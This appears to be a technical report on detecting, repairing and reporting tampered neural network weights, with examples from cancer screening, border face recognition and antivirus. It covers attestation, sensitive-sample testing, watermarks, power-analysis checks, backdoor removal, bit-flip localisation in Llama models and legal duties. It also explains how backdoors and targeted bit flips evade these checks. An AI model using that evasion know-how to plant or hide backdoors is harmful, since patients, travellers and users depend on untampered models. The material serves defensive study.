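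The attacker may also control the machine that computes the hash. Someone with administrator rights can make the hashing program report the old, correct value. Hashing on the graphics processor may not help either, because an attacker with as much control as GPUBreach gives could presumably alter the hashing code.

Some processors can isolate a program's memory from everyone else on the machine, including the administrator. When the program starts, the processor measures what is running and signs the measurement with a key built into the chip. Another computer can check this signed measurement, called an attestation, before relying on the machine.

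Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a system from OPAQUE that builds on this. The developer encrypts the weights, and a separate server releases the key only to a machine whose attestation meets the developer's conditions. OPAQUE designed the system to stop customers from misusing a developer's weights, but a hospital could use the same mechanism to ensure that only approved software handles its model. An attacker who had tampered with that software beforehand would not receive the key.

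OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but all 91 tests in its public suite use artificial attestations, and none verifies a real graphics processor. Attackers with physical access have extracted keys from protected chips, and a signature made with a stolen key looks the same as a genuine one. The attestation describes the machine at launch, so the operator would still want to repeat the hash later, inside the protected memory.

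### How much random testing can find

Many customers can't read the weights because they use the network through a cloud service or in a sealed device. They could ask the provider for a hash, but a dishonest provider, or an intruder in the provider's systems, can send the hash of the intact file while running a different model. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif proposes that providers sign each answer together with the model version that produced it, but notes that no production system does this yet.

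With only black-box access, the customer can send test inputs and compare the answers with those the approved model gave. If tampering changes the answers to a share p of all inputs, k randomly chosen tests will include at least one changed answer with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The number of tests needed for a 95% chance is therefore roughly 3/p:

| Share of inputs with a changed answer | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
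|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |
| None without the trigger | No number is enough |

In the last row p is zero, so the formula gives zero for every k, however long the testing goes on.

Choosing test inputs well helps more than adding more of them. In the screening example, the altered software missed 24 cancers per 100,000 people that the approved software had found. A tester who picks people at random needs about 12,500 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a changed answer. A tester who uses only known cancers needs 74 for the same chance, because the answer changed for 24 of the 600 cancers, or 4%. With 200 known cancers, the chance rises to 99.97%. These figures assume that the hospital has saved the approved software's answer to each image and that its image collection includes the affected subgroup.

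The same applies to the hidden malware family, which accounted for five of a million files a day. Testing would reveal it after about 600,000 random files, or about 600 files that the vendor already knows to be malicious, provided the family was among them. If its author hasn't released it yet, p is zero for this collection too.

### Sensitive samples

*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) presents a more efficient way to choose the inputs. The customer uses a copy of the approved model to calculate "sensitive samples", which are inputs whose outputs shift as much as possible when the weights change even slightly. The customer records the correct outputs and later sends the samples to the cloud service like any other query.

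If an attacker changes the weights W by a small amount ΔW, the output f(W, x) for an input x changes by approximately

f(W + ΔW, x) − f(W, x) ≈ (∂f/∂W) ΔW

The customer doesn't know ΔW but can make the other factor large. A sensitive sample v is the input that does this best:

v = the x that maximises ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²

The expression between the bars contains the slope of every output with respect to every weight. Squaring these slopes and adding them up gives the sensitivity.

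Kissner gives the example of a single neuron with weights 0.5 and −0.2 and a bias of 0.1. While the neuron is active, the slope of its output with respect to each weight is the input that the weight multiplies, and the slope with respect to the bias is 1. If someone changes the second weight to −0.21 and the neuron stays active, its output changes by −0.01 times the second input.

| Inputs | Sensitivity | Output before | Output after |
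|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 4 + 9 + 1 = 14 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 10 and 10 | 100 + 100 + 1 = 201 | 3.10 | 3.00 |
| 2 and 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The change is easier to see with the second pair of inputs than with the first. It can't be seen with the third pair, because the total is negative with either weight and the neuron outputs zero.

A sample can miss tampering with neurons it doesn't activate, so one sample is rarely enough for a whole network. He and colleagues generate many candidates and pick them one at a time, always taking the one that activates the most neurons that the samples already chosen don't. They stop when they have the number of samples they want.

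Each sample also has to stay close to an ordinary image, because an attacker who recognised the test images could run the intact model on them and the altered one on all other inputs.

He and colleagues tried the method on several kinds of tampered network, including a face recognition network that identified anyone with a trigger as a person the attacker chose, traffic sign networks that misread stop signs, and a network that a provider secretly compressed to save storage. The samples detected more than 99.5% of the changes with fewer than ten queries, even when the service returned only the name of the most likely category. When it also returned probabilities or a ranking of several categories, fewer than three queries were enough.

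If ten independent inputs together detect 99.5% of changes, the testing formula implies that each input detects a change about 41% of the time. A random test image has a 0.1% chance of detecting a change that affects one ordinary image in 1,000.

In their experiments, He and colleagues calculated the sensitivity only for weights in the last layer, because the attacks known in 2018 all changed that layer. OneFlip and Weight Surgery also change the last layer, so the method may well catch them, but a change confined to an earlier layer could be harder to detect. Lazarus is probably harder still, because its neurons are nearly inactive without the trigger both before and after the edit, so the edit would barely change the output for ordinary-looking samples. The method would also miss the backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, since no efficient program can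 find them by sending inputs.

The customer also needs new samples, calculated from the approved weights, after every legitimate update. If the vendor keeps those weights secret, the customer has to trust the vendor to supply genuine samples.

### Fragile watermarks and power readings

A developer can also build the check into the weights with a fragile watermark, a hidden mark that breaks when the weights change. In a simple version for 8-bit weights, the developer could set aside the lowest bit of 256 weights, use a secret key to compute a 256-bit code from all the other bits in the network, and write the code into the bits set aside. This moves each of the 256 weights by at most one step, which hardly affects the network's answers. If someone later changes any bit in the network, the stored code no longer matches the one computed from the other bits.

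The mark that Abuadbba and colleagues proposed for vendors and their customers is also a fragile watermark. It is stored in the weights, so unlike a signature, it can't get lost when someone copies the model from one system to another. But, as Paul and Zuzak point out, checking it requires full access to the weights and an owner willing to modify the model. A customer with only black-box access can't use it. Like a signature, it breaks after legitimate retraining and can't reveal tampering that happened before the developer added it.

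Paul and Zuzak's own method, Michscan, checks the weights through the device's power consumption, without access to the weights or help from the owner. A processor's power consumption depends slightly on the numbers it is working with, so altered weights change it slightly. The customer measures the voltage across a small resistor in the device's power supply while the network processes an input, and compares the reading with a template recorded when the device was new and known to be clean.

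The readings from an intact network and a poisoned one differ only slightly. In an opening experiment by Paul and Zuzak, electrical noise hid the difference in a single reading, but it was plain after they averaged 150 readings. Taking that many would be too slow for daily use, so Michscan applies a statistical method, the Mann–Whitney U test, to readings from only five runs. The test ranks the values from two groups by size and calculates how likely it is that one group would rank so much higher than the other by chance.

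In 1,600 tests, Michscan detected every altered network and raised no false alarms. The tests used four small networks running on a microcontroller, a simple one-chip computer. The attacks were a backdoor, poisoned retraining and faults in the stored weights. For each detection, the probability that an intact network would have produced such readings was below 1 in 100,000.

This is a strong result for a method that does not read the weights. But by the testing formula, 1,600 tests without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.19%. At that rate, a device that checked itself every minute could raise two or three false alarms a day. Old components, other temperatures or a different power supply might cause more.

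The method also requires someone to attach equipment that measures the device's power consumption, which cloud customers can't do with a remote server. If the manufacturer had altered the weights or added a circuit like HAMLOCK's before the template was recorded, the template would include the tampering. Paul and Zuzak don't claim that Michscan works on large networks.

### Choosing checks for the three systems

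A hospital usually buys its diagnostic software and may never see the weights, so its best first step is to use the purchase contract to require a signature that covers the weights, the thresholds and any trained prompts, and software that verifies this signature every time it starts. The hospital can then run its own set of images of known cancers through the software after each update and at regular intervals, and ask the vendor about any answer that differs from the saved answer. The set should include images from each scanner the hospital uses, with new ones added whenever it buys another scanner. If the software runs on the hospital's own server, switching on error-correcting memory is sensible. Protected hardware is probably worth its cost only on a rented machine shared with other customers.

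If one central service compares the faces for every gate, as at the US border, the gate operator has only one model to protect and can hash its weights in memory every few minutes, preferably on protected hardware. Khan and colleagues propose comparing the network's earlier layers with its last, which would also help if the approved copy itself might be compromised.

Door cameras that run their own network are harder to check. An operator who can read the weights out of a camera should compare them with the reference copy during maintenance. Otherwise, the best option is to test the camera with sensitive samples from the vendor, but the camera has to report its embedding or at least a similarity score. Knowing only whether the door opened is not enough for the method to work well. Michscan might suit a very small device, though most face recognition networks are much larger than those it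 was tested on.

An antivirus vendor has full access to its own weights, so it can use the strongest checks and has little reason to use black-box methods on its own servers. It should sign the model together with the program, make the product refuse a model without a valid signature, and compare the weights running on its servers with the reference copy after every release. Customers' computers are less trustworthy because malware with administrator rights can falsify a local check. The vendor could send each installation a few harmless sensitive samples and check the scores it returns, although a capable attacker could fake those too.

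The vendor is most vulnerable before it signs a model, because it trains on files from strangers and its own staff can modify the model. It therefore has to screen the training files and record where each one came from, and it should require a second person to approve every model before anyone signs it.

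## When a check fails: stopping, restoring, reviewing and reporting

A check can fail without tampering, for example because someone installed an approved update without recording its hash or because copying damaged the file. The operator should look at the release records first and save a copy of the deployed weights, including those in memory, before anybody restarts the machine. A restart can erase a change that existed only in memory, along with the evidence of it.

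After a check fails, the operator decides whether to stop the model, restores the approved weights, reviews the decisions the altered model made and reports the incident. Some reporting deadlines start when the organisation learns of the problem, so the operator may have to begin reporting before finishing the other steps.

### Whether to stop the model

When a check fails, the operator usually knows that the weights have changed but not what the change does. Stopping the altered model makes sense if the fallback is likely to do less harm.

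Breast screening has a good fallback because radiologists can read the images themselves. They already read every image where software only advises, and they take over its images where it reports alone, as happens when Vara's monitoring system detects a problem. Suppose a programme examines 1,000 women a day and its software clears half of them alone. If the programme stops the software, two radiologists each have 500 more examinations to read a day. At 30 seconds per examination, the median for untagged images in the German study, that takes each of them just over four hours. A short-staffed programme could probably manage this for a few days, but after that unread scans would pile up.

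A clinic that screens for diabetic eye disease may have nobody who can read the photographs. It can still send them to a specialist, but patients then have to wait for a result.

Stopping the network is much more disruptive at a border. The airport in the earlier example checks 2,000 of its 100,000 daily travellers by hand, and without the network it would have to check them all. At one minute each, this would take about 1,670 hours, or more than 200 eight-hour shifts. Closing the gates would strand the travellers and opening them would let everyone through, so the practical fallback is for officers to check passports and fingerprints, with long queues. The airport could also keep using the cameras to retrieve records but have an officer compare every face with the photo. An office can stop its network more easily, because it can use badges, PINs and a guard for a few days.

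For malware detection, switching off the network may be worse than leaving it on. In the earlier example of one million files a day, the other layers caught 80% of the malware that the network missed. If they caught 80% of all malware, 200 malicious files a day would get past the product without the network, compared with 11 with the altered network, which hid one malware family. The figure of 200 is probably too high, because the files a network misses tend to be difficult for the other layers too. Even so, switching off the network would be the better choice only if the backdoor protected unusually harmful malware. A vendor can also go back to the previous approved version of the model.

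### Restoring the reference copy

Before restoring anything, the operator has to shut the attacker out by changing passwords and replacing any signing key that may have leaked. Otherwise the attacker can alter the weights again. The operator then loads the reference copy, hashes it in memory, runs the saved test cases on it and compares the results with the recorded answers.

Restoring the weights from a reference copy fails if that copy is also bad. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) note in *BitFlipScope* that stored copies of large models can become corrupted too, and that operators often store them in pieces or as a series of changes, which makes restoring them slower. If someone added a backdoor before the model was approved, restoring the reference copy brings it back. The operator then needs an older version, or the original from a developer further up the supply chain.

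Restoring the file also doesn't help for long if the fault is in memory. An attacker who can use Rowhammer can flip the bits again, so the operator should move the model to a machine that nobody else uses and switch on error correction. If the check fails again in the same place after a clean reload, the memory is the likely cause.

Recovery is harder if the chip maker is dishonest. Restoring clean weights should disable a backdoor like HAMLOCK, whose extra circuit does nothing without the altered weights. But if the chip maker also wrote the software that loads the model, that software could alter the weights again, so replacing the device is safest.

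A vendor that restores a model on its customers' computers is releasing an urgent update, and the update itself can do harm. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update accidentally crashed about 8.5 million computers. Many of them couldn't download the correction, so someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file. CrowdStrike had sent the update to everyone at once, and afterwards it promised to release such updates in stages, as it already did with its models. If it had sent the update to 1% of customers first and stopped there, about 85,000 computers would have crashed.

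Staged release is harder to justify when customers already have a tampered model, because each delay leaves them with it for longer. Still, a first stage on the vendor's own computers might take only an hour. A vendor can also restore an earlier model faster than it can release a new one, because customers' computers have already run the earlier one.

### Repairing a malware detector without a clean copy

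Some buyers have no trustworthy version to restore. Nguyen and colleagues designed PBP for a buyer whose malware detector has a backdoor and who has a small set of correctly labeled training files without the trigger.

PBP first trains a new network on the clean data while making the averages and spreads of its internal values match those recorded during the suspect network's training. The recorded values include the effect of the poisoned files, so the new network has to reproduce the backdoor to match them. PBP marks the weights that this training pushes hardest to change as probably responsible for the backdoor.

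It then adds random noise to the suspect network's weights and retrains the network on the clean data. In every second step it moves the marked weights the wrong way:

θ(new) = θ(old) − α m ∇C(θ(old))

This is the ordinary training formula with one extra factor, m, which is −1 for marked weights and 1 for all others. The reversed steps remove what the marked weights had learned, and the normal steps in between preserve the network's accuracy.

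| Data used for the repair | Trigger works before | Trigger works after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows files, 10% of the training data | 98.8–99.4% | 15.4–17.8% | 98.9–99.0% | 96.4–96.6% |
| Android apps, 10% | 82.9–99.9% | 0.9–13.3% | 98.5–98.6% | 96.6–96.9% |
| Android apps, 1% | 82.9–99.0% | 0.7–4.0% | 98.5–98.7% | 91.3–95.7% |

The ranges cover detectors with 0.5 to 5% of their training data poisoned. PBP is a big improvement on five other ways of retraining, which left the Windows trigger working on more than 99% of malware. The Windows trigger is unusually hard to remove because it consists of features typical of clean files. Even a network trained without poisoned files let through about 70% of the malware carrying the trigger.

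Even this small loss of accuracy would be a serious problem for a vendor, because Nguyen and colleagues say it comes from clean files that the repaired network calls malicious. Half of the Windows test files were clean, so a drop of 2.5 percentage points in accuracy means that the network wrongly flags about another 5% of the clean files. At one million clean files a day, it would block about 50,000 more of them. Further training recovered up to 1.4 points on the Android apps, though in one case the trigger then worked slightly more often. Nguyen and colleagues tested PBP only on backdoors from poisoned training data, so it may work less well on weights edited after training.

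### Locating and reversing bit flips

BitFlipScope looks for flipped bits in language models. Such a model is a stack of blocks, and each block adds its own contribution F to a running result h:

h(next) = h + s × F(h)

Karamat and colleagues varied s, which is normally 1, across eight values between 0.6 and 1.4, one block at a time, and measured the model's error on multiple-choice questions. The error hardly changed when the block was intact, but if the block was damaged, the error rose sharply as s increased and fell as s decreased. In the smaller of two models, as few as 64 questions were enough to identify the damaged block in all four places they tested.

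Without a clean copy, they repaired the model by setting s to zero for the damaged block, which removes its contribution altogether:

| Model | Before the flip | After the flip | Damaged block switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 61.0% | 3.2% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 69.0% | 3.9% | 56.0% |

Guessing would score 25%, so the damaged models had probably stopped giving usable answers. The repair recovers about four fifths of the lost accuracy, which is remarkable without any training. But a hospital shouldn't resume using a medical model that has lost ten or more points of accuracy, except perhaps for tasks where a mistake does no harm.

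If a clean copy of the model is available, BitFlipScope compares it with the damaged one block by block and replaces only the damaged weights. This restored the original accuracy every time. In one example, it took 16.8 million weight comparisons instead of 1.88 billion. The method is less useful for much smaller networks, such as those that read scans or compare faces, because the operator can replace the whole file in seconds. Knowing which weights changed still helps an investigation.

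Without a clean copy of the model, BitFlipScope's search depends on the damage increasing the error on ordinary questions. A good backdoor doesn't increase that error, so the search would probably miss it.

### Weights that carry their own repair data

Owners can also prepare for damage. The fragile watermarks described earlier only reveal a change, but *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2023) proposes one that can also undo it. The method keeps the 11 most important bits of each 32-bit weight and uses most of the others for the watermark. Some of these bits form a check on the weight itself, and the rest hold a scrambled copy of the important bits of another weight, selected with a secret key. If a weight fails its check, the owner recovers its value from the weight that holds the copy.

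Recovery fails when both weights have changed. If an attacker changes a share p of the weights at random, the share that the owner can't recover is about

p × p

or 4% when p is 20%. This roughly fits the experiments, in which three of the four networks recovered well as long as no more than about 20% of the weights had changed. The fourth, a small digit-reading network, coped with much more. Recovered values are also imprecise. A weight of 0.107 would come back as about 0.094 if the owner sets the missing bits to zero.

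Overwriting so many bits lowered one network's accuracy from 73.9% to 58.3%, but adjusting one remaining bit in many of the weights brought it back to 74.0%. Gao and colleagues tested recovery only against random changes in the first layer of small image networks, not against a backdoor.

The newest method of this kind uses an error-correcting code, as error-correcting memory does, but needs no additional memory. In *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) first measure which layers are most sensitive to flipped bits. They then calculate check bits for the top bits of those layers' weights and store the check bits in the lowest bits of the weights in less sensitive layers.

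The version for deliberate attacks can correct up to four wrong bits in each group of 24 weights. An attacker can defeat it by concentrating bit flips in the same groups. When each group consisted of neighbouring weights, 500 chosen flips put more than four wrong bits in 22 groups, and a small image network's accuracy fell to 10.1%, no better than guessing. Rahaman and colleagues then used a secret key to scatter the weights among the groups. The same 500 flips put at most three wrong bits in any group, and accuracy after correction was 94.9%.

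The method can protect at most about 48% of the weights, because the check bits must fit in the other layers. In another experiment it protected a tenth of a network and corrected every error there, but accuracy stayed at 1.5% because the bit flips had also damaged the rest. The method protects only quantized weights, so the high-precision values that CoarseHammer attacks would probably need separate protection. It can't restore a file in which an attacker has replaced most of the weights, so the owner still needs a reference copy.

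### Reviewing past decisions

Restoring the weights doesn't correct the answers that the altered model has already given. Usually nobody knows when the change happened, so the review has to go back to the last passed check that could have detected it. If the weights were altered in memory but not in the file, last night's hash of the file doesn't show that the model was intact then, and the review starts at the last memory check or restart.

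The time between checks therefore determines how many decisions need a review. For the screening programme, the airport and the antivirus vendor in the examples above, and with the work spread evenly over the day, the numbers are:

| Time since the last good check | Women screened | Travellers | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 42 | 4,167 | 41,667 |
| One day | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
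| 30 days | 30,000 | 3 million | 30 million |

The operator can run the saved inputs through the clean weights, so that people only have to examine the cases where the answer changes. In the earlier screening example, altered weights hid 24 cancers among 100,000 people, which is about seven among 30,000. Doctors would have to call back those seven women and any others whose answers had changed. At five files a day, the review would find 150 files from the hidden malware family.

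This review can find a backdoor that tests miss, because if the attacker has used the backdoor, the saved inputs contain the trigger. The cases where the answer changes may also show what the attacker wanted.

Reviewing past decisions only works if someone has kept the inputs. Hospitals normally store their scans. An antivirus vendor may never have received the files that its customers' computers classified as clean, so those computers would have to scan their own disks again, and they would still miss malware that had deleted itself. At the US border, short retention periods for photographs protect travellers' privacy but may leave nothing to review. An office that no longer has its photographs could send employees a list of their own entries and ask whether they recognise them all.

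How much harm the operator can still undo depends on how long the tampering went undetected. A woman whose cancer the software missed last week can still be tested with little delay, but after two years the cancer may have spread. If the software wrongly flagged a patient, doctors can cancel her follow-up appointment, but they can't undo a biopsy. If a stranger has entered a building, the company can change its locks and passwords, but it can't retrieve copied documents. After a malware infection, backups can restore encrypted files and users can change stolen passwords, but they can't retrieve data that the malware has sent out. Wrongly blocked programs are the easiest to restore, because antivirus products usually keep them in quarantine.

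### Reporting and legal duties

An operator should tell the vendor first, because other customers may have the same altered model. Hospitals and device makers in the United States may also have to report to the authorities.

Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required companies that apply to sell an internet-capable medical device to plan how they will find and fix security vulnerabilities after the sale. They must also provide patches and list the device's software components. Under the FDA's reporting rules, a manufacturer has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The deadline is five working days when the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

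Hospitals have ten working days to report a device-related death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a device-related serious injury to the manufacturer. Doctors' offices have no such duty, although some use automatic retinal screening. None of these rules mentions altered models. Weights that make a device miss cancers would presumably count as a malfunction, but a hospital that discovers changed weights before anyone is harmed may not have to report them.

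The EU's AI Act is more explicit. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. It names data poisoning and "model poisoning", the manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. A backbone that a dishonest supplier has tampered with fits that description. Only the general wording about outsiders covers a change to the weights after approval, whether in a file or in memory.

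These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under EU safety law. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) names medical devices among these products.

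The Act's list includes cameras that search crowds for wanted people, but not gates that only confirm travellers are who they claim to be. It also leaves out malware detectors, so an antivirus vendor's duties come mainly from general cybersecurity law.

A manufacturer that has sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it changes the design significantly. But in the European Union, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

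Two other duties in the Act, which start on the same dates, will matter after a failed check. An organisation that has reason to think a high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or rights must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws say otherwise. For systems that identify people at a distance, the logs must include the pictures that led to a match. An operator could re-run those pictures to find people the altered network wrongly matched, but the Act doesn't require keeping pictures of people the network failed to recognise.
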